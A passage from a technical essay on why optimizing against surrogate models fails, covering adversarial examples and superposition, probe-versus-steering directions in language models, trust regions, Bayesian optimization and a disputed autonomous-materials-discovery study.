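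A rival explanation is that the failure comes from how networks store information. Researchers often describe a network's activations as a sum of *features*, such as "is in French", each with its own direction. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can still store 100 features there by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called *superposition*, as long as only a few are active at a time.

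Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gives

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few of them, so the sum stays small. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of feature $j$ by 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, but here the sensitivity comes from compression. The unrelated features need not predict the label.

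*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but it drew only tentative conclusions about real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that increasing superposition in such networks made them more vulnerable, and that training them to be robust reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Robustly trained versions had activations that were easier to reconstruct from a small number of features, which suggests less superposition. They could not change the superposition in that classifier directly to test whether its robustness changed.

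*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task where the right answer could be computed after any change. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

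They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the number of dimensions in the last layer. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the last layer therefore can't be the whole cause, although earlier layers may also have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

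The relabelling experiment doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the data or in how a network compresses features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes activate combinations of useful features because those features overlap in the network, and that a new network can learn from those combinations. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set containing mainly the patterns that a robust classifier uses, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. This suggests that the data is at fault, though a network trained on fewer patterns also has less to compress.

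### The price of robustness

Robust training works only partly, even after a decade of research. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The results below are for the most robust classifier on each of two image sets and the best ordinary classifier.

| Image set | Allowed change per pixel (0 to 1 scale) | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, unchanged images |
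|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |

Part of the gap exists because the ordinary classifiers have better designs. The robust classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. The newest robust classifier in the comparison dates from 2024.

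Training also takes longer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that a typical robust training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however large the network and dataset. People also reached only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed.

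A network can be robustly trained after ordinary training, but this too lowers its ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) started with two networks that recognize places from photographs and had no robustness at all. On one of them, three passes of plain robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points. A gentler method lowered it by 4.6 points and reached a robust accuracy of 47.3%.

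A designer may accept such a loss more readily than someone who needs a classifier, because the designer cares about the quality of the designs the search finds. But robust training teaches a surrogate to ignore tiny changes, and some of those changes affect how well a design works. A surrogate trained this way would miss the slight turn of a leg that ruined one of the simulated robots.

### Does staying near the data help?

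Limiting distance from the data should prevent failures that occur only far from it, but it helps much less against adversarial directions. In the linear example, a limit of 0.01 per input still allows a false gain of 1. A limit of 0.001 reduces that to 0.1, but it also rules out almost any real improvement.

A designer who can run some real tests can tell the two failures apart by comparing the surrogate's accuracy on the search's proposals with its accuracy on random changes of the same size to the same records. If the surrogate is accurate for the random changes but not for the proposals, the search has found a sensitive direction close to the data. If it is wrong about both, the whole region is unfamiliar. The handwritten digits with tiny changes are a clear case of a sensitive direction, and pure noise is a clear case of an unfamiliar region, where no search is needed to find errors.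 When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98% of the time.

The number of inputs matters too. When a linear model's $n$ weights are of similar size, a change aligned with them moves the output about $\sqrt n$ times as far as a random change. That factor is about 8 for the 60 numbers of the Ant robot, 72 for the 5,126 numbers of the Hopper controller and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A DNA sequence of eight letters allows no tiny changes. Adversarial directions are therefore a more plausible explanation for failures with Hopper than with Ant or short DNA sequences.

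A designer can require proposals to look plausible instead of limiting distance. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this together with robust training. They searched only among the outputs of an image generator, so every candidate contained something like an object. For each pair among four robust classifiers, they looked for images that the two confidently gave different labels and then asked 60 people to choose between those labels.

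Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. Because the two classifiers disagreed about every image, the average across all four had to be 50%, but a classifier with the same boundary as people could have scored about 86%. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues point out that robust training controls a classifier's outputs only within a small distance of the training images, and their search could go further. A distance limit and robust training can therefore work together only if the limit keeps the search within the range the training covered. For ImageNet classifiers like these, that range is 4/255 per pixel, far too little to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat.

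## Fourth explanation: what predicts a behaviour need not cause it

A surrogate fitted to observations learns what correlates with an outcome, and its predictions for a design hold only if the outcome depends on what the design changes. A barometer, for example, can forecast rain well, but moving its needle by hand won't make it rain. Luck doesn't explain this failure, because the forecasts are good, and neither does distance from the data, because someone can set the needle to an ordinary reading.

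More records of the same kind do not help. Suppose two numbers inside a network, A and B, are equal on every text anyone has recorded, and the strength of some behaviour always equals them both. A surrogate that predicts the behaviour as half of A plus half of B will be right about every new text. If we add 2 to B, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1, but the actual gain is 0 if the later layers use only A and 2 if they use only B. Recording a million more texts would not show which case holds, because A and B would still be equal on all of them, but a single intervention would.

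*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies models that control robots and separates three properties of a signal that a probe finds. *Weak decodability* means the probe works on new data like its training data. *Strong decodability* means it still works after someone changes the input, for example by swapping the robot's instruction for one about a blue bowl. *Steerability* means the model also uses the signal to make decisions. More data of the same kind can establish only weak decodability, and even strong decodability doesn't guarantee steerability.

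### The probe and the mean difference

The two standard ways of building a steering vector show the problem exactly. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference between texts with a property and texts without it. The *within-class covariance* $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. A probe with weights $w$ gives activations $h$ the score $w^\top h$. It separates the classes well if their average scores are far apart compared with the spread within each class, so the best probe maximizes

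$$\frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}$$

Setting the gradient to zero shows that $\Sigma_W w$ must point along $\Delta\mu$, which gives

$$w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, then finds the same direction given enough data.

The inverse covariance divides by variance, so the probe gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. In the earlier example with two measurements, the classes differed by 2 in the first and by 0.2 in the second, and the best probe weights them 1 and 10. A push of length 1 along the probe moves the first measurement by about 0.1 and the second by almost 1, which is about five times the gap between the classes in the second measurement. A push of the same length along the mean difference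 moves the first by almost 1 and the second by about 0.1. The probe therefore steers a tenth as strongly as the mean difference if later layers respond only to the first measurement, and ten times as strongly if they respond only to the second. We can't tell from the recorded activations which is true.

A good probe can even put weight on a number whose average is the same in both classes. Suppose one number contains a signal plus background noise, and another contains mostly the same noise. The class averages differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. Within each class, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best probe takes the first number and subtracts 0.9 times the second, which cancels much of the noise. This raises the *AUROC*, the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, from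 0.76 to 0.95. But when the probe is used as a steering vector, it also pushes down the second number, which has nothing to do with the property.

Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. A linear model's weights are a *filter*, which extracts a signal from the measurements. The *pattern* is how the signal appears in them. Multiplying the filter by the overall covariance of the measurements, $\Sigma_h$, gives the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this to the best probe. If $\pi$ is the share of texts with the property, then

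$$\Sigma_h\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu=\bigl(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\bigr)\,\Delta\mu$$

The bracket is a number, so the pattern is a multiple of the mean difference. In the noise example, with equal classes, the filter $(1,-0.9)$ gives the pattern $(0.44,\,0)$, and the irrelevant second number drops out. The equation uses the true averages and covariances, so the filter and the pattern remain different however many texts the researcher collects.

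*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) summarizes work by Park and colleagues, who argue that the vectors for reading and for steering should agree if one measures angles with a suitable "causal inner product". This is compatible with the equation, in which a change of geometry also turns one vector into the other. But simply adding a probe's weights to the activations omits that change.

The mean difference is still only an observed association, but it at least moves activations the way they differ between the two kinds of text.

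### Fourteen directions in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters in language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, which works like the damping of the weak knob. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that makes full use of the covariance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from $\tau/1000$ to $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself.

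They used every direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, for truthful answers and for positive reviews. Stronger steering changes all of the model's behaviour more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the likelihood of the right answer relative to the most likely wrong one, and for sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

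The best probes had $\lambda$ at $\tau$ or $3\tau$ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Effects in the table are scaled so that the mean difference has an effect of 1.

| Property and model | $\lambda=\tau$, main run | $\lambda=\tau$, matched texts | Chosen direction, main run | Chosen direction, matched texts |
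|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The last two columns show how well the direction that steered best on one half of the test items steered on the other half. Using separate halves keeps a lucky choice of direction from inflating the result. In the main run, the texts used to build the directions differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker built the directions from up to 120 words of each review but steered on its first 24 words plus the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The matched run used the same kind of text for building and steering.

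Directions that detect truthfulness very well usually steer it weakly. Gemma's value of 1.30 is less of an exception than it looks, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. The advantage of intermediate directions is much less stable. In the main run they steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts the gain disappeared in two of the three models.

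Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model with six of the directions, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and property. In 59 of them, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that probed best, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer towards truthfulness. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference only at some layers.

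They also tried to predict the steering effects by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference matters. Directions near the probe end had a cosine similarity of just 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The predictions had correlations of 0.91 or more with the measured curves but were too low for sentiment, so other parts of the push must also matter. Raising the likelihood of the right answer also doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives.

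The mean difference does not always steer well, however. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions in a Llama model, such as a request for JSON against one for plain text. The mean difference separated the cases best, but steering with it raised the rate of the wanted behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering with the average of four probes, one per conflict, raised it to 0.530. The vector that steered best differed between the two studies, but in neither was it the one that separated the classes best.

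### Correctness that can be read but not steered

Steering a model towards right answers would be more useful than steering it towards cheerful ones. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a way to do this in a model small enough to search thoroughly. They trained this 3-million-parameter model from scratch on ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which it must combine some of six numbers to reach a target, such as $10\times50-75$ to make 425. The model writes out each step and can return to an earlier position when an attempt fails. It solved 71% of the problems.

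Probes could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC well above chance early in the model's reasoning and about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with the probe vector, the mean-difference vector and a vector they optimized directly. To optimize the third, they froze the model and used gradients to find the vector that made a correct final answer most likely.

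None of the vectors reliably helped. When they were applied to the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, no setting corrected more than 5 answers out of 256. In settings where each corrected 5, the mean difference spoiled 4 others and the optimized vector spoiled 3. The probe, applied to all 22 available heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at other strengths, at other positions and in other parts of the network gave equally mixed results, and more frequent steering mainly spoiled more answers. The vectors did change how long the model reasoned and how often it backtracked.

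With 256 problems, a true gain of about two points in any one setting could easily go unnoticed, but a large and dependable gain would have shown up somewhere in the study's 236 settings. The high AUROC is also less impressive than it sounds, because by the end of the reasoning the model has already completed most of the steps that determine whether its answer is right.

The optimized vector is the most informative of the three. Nwadike and colleagues chose it for its effect on the network, so the difference between a filter and a pattern can't explain why it failed. But its training objective was still a surrogate, the likelihood of the right answer after reasoning the model had already written. In the test, the steered model wrote new reasoning, which the objective didn't cover.

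Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar gap in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering medical exam questions. The study examined wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common kind of error would have scored 66.7%.

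Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, on up to 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Vectors aimed at specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Pushing along a direction common to all the error types lowered it by 12.1 points.

When Liu removed the direction associated with these errors from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model's computation therefore seems to depend on this direction, or on something that overlaps with it, but pushing the activations along it doesn't correct the errors. A small trained network that adjusted the activations differently for each input did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. The p-value was 0.025, which is modest evidence in a study with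 dozens of tests.

### A perfect score from the probe itself

A researcher can miss this gap entirely by letting the probe judge the steering. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train probes with a carefully chosen ridge penalty and use their weights as steering vectors. Suppose a probe with weights $\omega$ gives the current activations a score $g$, which it converts to a probability. To reach a target probability $p_0$, they add the unit vector along $\omega$ with strength

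$$\alpha=\frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-g}{\|\omega\|}$$

unless the activations already meet the target. They report a success rate of 1.000 on all four datasets and in both directions, where success means that the probe's own probability reached 0.9999 or fell to 0.0001.

This is exact inversion, in which the formula solves the probe for the desired score, so the probe gives that score whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of success doesn't guarantee good results. They also ran an outside test, in which a language model that wasn't told which method had produced each text rated the sentiment of movie reviews from 1 to 10. In the 160 of 300 cases where every method gave valid output, the average rating rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with it, compared with 2.14 for a rival method. The vectors did move the text in the right direction,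 but by far less than a perfect success rate would suggest.

### Where a simple direction works

Simple directions do control some behaviours. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction, a mean difference, controls whether chat models refuse a request. Liu checked the medical experiment's code by testing it on refusal, and steering worked. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found directions in two small models that can switch their output between English and Chinese or Spanish, although the middle layers resist the change.

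Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) even steered models successfully with probe weights in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to distinguish pairs of prompts that framed the same question differently, for example by asking for an immediate answer or for all the reasoning. Steering a 30-billion-parameter model along the resulting direction shortened its answers by 28%, and its accuracy on maths problems rose from 81% to 88%. Another probe distinguished prompts that called the model an expert from prompts that called it small and error-prone. Steering a 14-billion-parameter model with this probe raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. Models of that size usually solve most such school-level problems, so something in the set-up may have lowered this model's accuracy.

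One plausible difference is whether the same change is right for every prompt, since a fixed vector always adds the same thing. Refusing, writing in Chinese and answering briefly are much the same instruction whatever the question, but the correct answer depends on the question. A vector can't contain the answers to every question, though it could improve accuracy by changing a general habit, as the one for shorter answers may have done.

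Sadeghi and Becker have evidence for this from a single vector. They steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random vector with the same side effect. Among wrong answers to questions that the model had got right in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, about as many as the random vector did (6%, 6% and 9%), though each model had at most 71 such questions.

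Liu suggests measuring how much of a direction is specific to the behaviour. The share was 0.999 for refusal. For the medical errors it was at most 0.21, and the rest coincided with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Pushing along a shared direction disturbs whatever else depends on it. However, the comparison covers only two behaviours, so it can't establish a threshold.

Neither idea explains every case. Li and colleagues' probes could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt asked for an explanation suited to a researcher or to a five-year-old. Adapting to the audience seems as general a habit as brevity, but steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent the audience but don't use that representation when they write. They may also have steered at the wrong layer or too weakly, since they used the layer where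 the probe was most accurate and a single strength each way.

The reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's output layer can't decode the relevant information from the activations. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear probe could decode it, so the gap is partly due to using too simple a decoder. Keeping only the directions that a linear readout could decode would have excluded these vectors.

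A signal read from a model's activations can still be useful without being used to steer the model. Liu had the medical model answer each question several times and used a correctness probe to choose among the answers, which requires no assumption about what changing the activations would do. Choosing among ten answers gave 70.7% accuracy, 5.3 points better than a single answer. However, choosing among three had already given 70.6%, while a simple majority vote improved from 69.2% with three answers to 72.7% with ten.

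## The case for surrogates: let the model propose and the real test decide

Many engineers routinely optimize surrogates and get designs that work. They answer the four explanations by arguing that a search fails when nobody tests its proposals until the end. Testing the top-ranked molecule reveals its true value, even if chance inflated its score. If someone follows the line fitted to three records and tests each new setting, they see the outcome drop at the third step and can turn back. On this view, a surrogate's mistakes only waste a few tests.

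The offline setting rules out such tests, but many designers can afford some. Two classical methods show how to use them.

### Trust regions

A *trust region* is the area around the current design where the designer relies on the surrogate. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) sets out the general procedure, which looks like this for someone who wants the largest outcome:

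1. Fit a surrogate $\hat f$ that approximates the true outcome $f$ near the current design $x$.
2. Find a step $s$, no longer than the region's radius, that the surrogate predicts will improve the outcome.
3. Run the real test at $x+s$.
4. If the predicted improvement is real, move there. Otherwise stay at $x$, shrink the radius and try again.

The designer judges the surrogate by the ratio of the real gain to the predicted one:

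$$\rho=\frac{f(x+s)-f(x)}{\hat f(x+s)-\hat f(x)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the surrogate predicted the gain well, so the designer can widen the region. According to *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026), a low ratio typically means the region is too large.

The three records from earlier had outcomes of 0, 1.75 and 3 at settings of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the true outcome at setting $x$ was $4x-x^2$. Suppose the designer starts at 1 with a radius of 0.5 and, before each step, fits a line to the three records nearest the current setting. The designer halves the radius after a failed step and otherwise keeps it the same.

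| Test | Setting | Predicted gain | Real gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Move |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Move |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | Stay at 2, halve the radius |

The three nearest records are now at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The line fitted to them is flat, so the search stops at 2, the true peak. The earlier search, with the same start and step size but no tests, ended at an outcome of 0. The search with tests reaches the exact peak this quickly because the example is symmetrical. In most problems the radius would shrink over several more steps, and if there were several peaks, the search might stop at a lower one.

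*Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the same idea to limits that an experiment must not break. Each limit has its own radius, which grows after an accurate prediction and shrinks after a poor one.

Shrinking the region helps only if the surrogate is more accurate for smaller changes. The surrogate with half of a behaviour attributed to a number B doesn't become more accurate if later layers don't use B. No matter how small the change to B, the real gain is 0, so the ratio of real to predicted gain stays at 0 until the designer refits the surrogate to the failed tests.

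### Bayesian optimization

*Bayesian optimization* allows longer jumps and uses the surrogate's uncertainty to decide which ones to test. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for tests that take minutes or hours and designs with fewer than 20 adjustable numbers.

The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which gives each design a normal distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outcomes of two designs should be related. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives the mean and variance for a design $x$:

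$$\mu(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\nu^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^\top(K+\nu^2I)^{-1}k(x)$$

Here $y$ lists the measured outcomes, $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of records, $k(x)$ holds its value for $x$ and each record, and $\nu^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measured outcomes, and the predicted variance is smallest near the records.

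The designer then tests the design with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best outcome so far, $y^*$, if a worse outcome counts as zero. *Thinking inside the box* (2022) traces the idea to Močkus in 1975 and calls it the most widely used rule of its kind. In the form for maximization, it equals

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\sigma(x)\bigl(z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

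where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance of a standard normal draw below $z$.

For the same three records, suppose the designer assumes that outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, that outcomes at settings one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and that the tests have no noise.

| Setting | Predicted outcome | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
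|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 1.19 | 2.53 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.89 | 0.31 |

Someone who tested the setting with the highest prediction would choose 1.5. Expected improvement is highest at 2, where the prediction is below the best recorded outcome but much less certain. It is zero at 1 because the designer already knows the outcome there. Testing 2 gives an outcome of 4, the true maximum.

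Conservative surrogates lower the scores of unfamiliar designs because they are risky. Bayesian optimization raises their scores, because a design that turns out badly uses up only one test and the result corrects the surrogate. A search should therefore favor uncertain designs if the designer can test them, and avoid them otherwise.

The method depends on accurate assumptions about uncertainty. If the designer had assumed a much smaller standard deviation, expected improvement would have been highest at the cautious choice of 1.5. *Thinking inside the box* also notes that more sophisticated rules do better when tests are noisy or the outcome has many peaks. When tests are noisy, the winner's result may again be partly luck, so the designer has to retest it to get an unbiased figure.

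### Searching a fitted simulator

Some designers run the whole search on a fixed surrogate and test a batch of proposals at the end. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, studied this approach for problems with a target outcome. In one problem, the task was to choose the radii and heights of four tiny cylinders so that the material reflects a target spectrum, described by 300 numbers.

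Ren and colleagues' *neural-adjoint method* fits a network to simulated designs, then runs the gradient search described earlier for a target outcome, starting from many random designs. They run the simulator on the designs with the best predictions out of 1,000 finished ones. They measure success by the *re-simulation error*, the gap between the target and the simulator's result for the design. They report the smallest error among the tested designs, so the final choice depends on the simulator's results.

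The plain method often ended up outside the range of the training data, where the network wrongly predicted a match. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues added a *boundary loss* for each adjustable number:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;|x-\mu_x|-\tfrac12R_x\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the number's average in the training data and $R_x$ is its range. The penalty is zero inside the range and grows steadily outside it.

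The paper illustrates the problem with a network fitted to one cycle of a sine wave. After one training run, the network happened to predict small values outside the range of its training data. After another, it predicted straight lines there, and some searches followed those lines to false solutions, with a re-simulation error of 0.7. With the boundary loss, the error fell to 0.004, about the same as the network's error within the range of the data.

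The results below show the effect on two harder problems, measured by the average error of the best of 200 tested proposals. In the ballistics problem, the designer chooses how to throw an object so that it lands in a given place.

| Boundary loss | Starting designs | Ballistics | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Uniform | 4.78 | 0.0000015 |
| Yes | Uniform | 0.0000035 | 0.0000009 |
| No | Tailored to the problem | 1.39 | 0.0000057 |
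| Yes | Tailored to the problem | 0.0000003 | 0.0000007 |

The ballistics result suggests that optimizing against a surrogate can fail even when the proposals are checked. The search without a penalty did terribly on average, even with 200 real tests for each target. Testing can only filter what the surrogate proposes, so it can't find a good solution if the surrogate never proposes one.

With both additions, the method had the lowest error on all four benchmark problems. Its lead was narrow on ballistics and the robot arm, but on the optical material its error was about a seventh of the next best method's. It was slow, though, taking 46 seconds to produce 1,000 optical designs, while the other methods took half a second or less.

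In the optical test, the "true" simulator was itself a group of networks, which Ren and colleagues trained on about 40,000 results from the original simulator because the original was too slow to share. They gave the group more data and larger networks than the surrogate so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. But the group's own mean squared error was 0.00006, about as large as the method's reported error of 0.000067, so the designs could miss their targets by more on the original simulator.

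These problems are also easier than the robot bodies in Design-Bench. A simulator can supply training data across the whole allowed range, and the targets were outcomes that some design in that range was known to produce, so staying inside the data ruled out few good answers. Someone trying to beat every recorded design has neither data across the whole range nor a target known to be achievable.

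### A disputed test of new materials

Materials databases now list huge numbers of compounds that nobody has made. The predictions that these compounds are stable come mostly from physics calculations rather than models fitted to experiments, but they serve the same purpose as a surrogate's predictions. In these calculations, a compound counts as stable if no mixture of other known or predicted compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy.

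In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds from 58 such predictions in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the calculations had assumed that each element had its own positions.

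X-rays can miss this difference, especially between elements with similar numbers of electrons. The laboratory also relied on models to interpret its tests. As Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, two machine-learning models identified the products from X-ray patterns, and an automated fitting program confirmed the result. The reference pattern for each target came from the predicted structure. Leeman and colleagues object that someone must also check whether known compounds explain the pattern equally well, not just look for evidence of the predicted compound.

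The Berkeley team later analysed the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also largely concede the point about novelty, saying that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. But their count still includes partly disordered versions of a target, which Leeman and colleagues would not accept as the predicted material.

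Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, used a stricter definition and tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together. Eight formed an ordered crystal with the target composition. Three of these were previously unreported compounds with the predicted structure. Of the failures, ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted compound or crystals indistinguishable from them by X-ray, and eleven separated into several materials.

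One warning sign was that the databases disagreed about whether 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one of them were stable. Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that eleven targets passed three quick checks: predicted stability, a low predicted chance of disorder, and a structure that would not distort by itself. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. They identified this combination of checks after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds.

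### What predictions may decide

Ma and Zhao turn the advice to check into a mathematical rule. They first show that a high *R-squared*, a common measure of accuracy, doesn't protect a search from a surrogate's errors. R-squared compares the surrogate's squared errors with the variation in the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average.

Suppose half of 1,000 designs are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A surrogate predicts every value correctly except for one worthless design, which it scores 1.1. Its R-squared is 0.995, but the design it scores highest is worthless. Conversely, a surrogate with errors so large that its R-squared is far below zero can still pick the best design if it ranks the designs correctly.

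Ma and Zhao also allow for small mistakes in the ranking. They prove that a surrogate's choice from every pool is within $\varepsilon$ of the best if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Checking one such comparison takes about as many tests as settling it without the surrogate, so they look for a way to check the surrogate as a whole.

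Their rule lets the designer use predictions in any way to choose what to try next, but only real tests can justify rejecting a candidate for good, stopping the search or reporting a value. If there is a 95% probability that all the confidence intervals based on those tests are correct, then there is at least a 95% probability that every conclusion drawn from them is correct, even if someone designed the surrogate to mislead.

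Without the rule, a program can choose a worthless design before running any tests. Suppose one design is worth 0 and another is worth 1, but the surrogate has them the wrong way round. If the program repeatedly records the surrogate's predictions as measurements, the averages stay wrong while the confidence intervals shrink, as they would with real repeated measurements. Eventually the intervals no longer overlap, and the program selects the design worth 0.

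Being certain of a choice under this rule can take a very large number of tests. In one experiment with noisy tests, Ma and Zhao needed about 480,000 on average to prove that a choice from 1,152 options fell short of the best by no more than 5% of the full range of values. A search that recommended the best option it had tested used 340. If the options on a fixed list share no known structure, predictions can't reduce the number of tests needed to prove which is best, because every option needs its own evidence. Predictions save tests when the designer only needs a good design and can generate candidates freely.

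### Fifty-nine champions or 6,000 random designs

Suppose a designer repeatedly generates 100 candidates and uses the one with the highest score. The designer wants 95% confidence that the surrogate over-predicts at most 5% of these top-scoring candidates by more than some tolerance.

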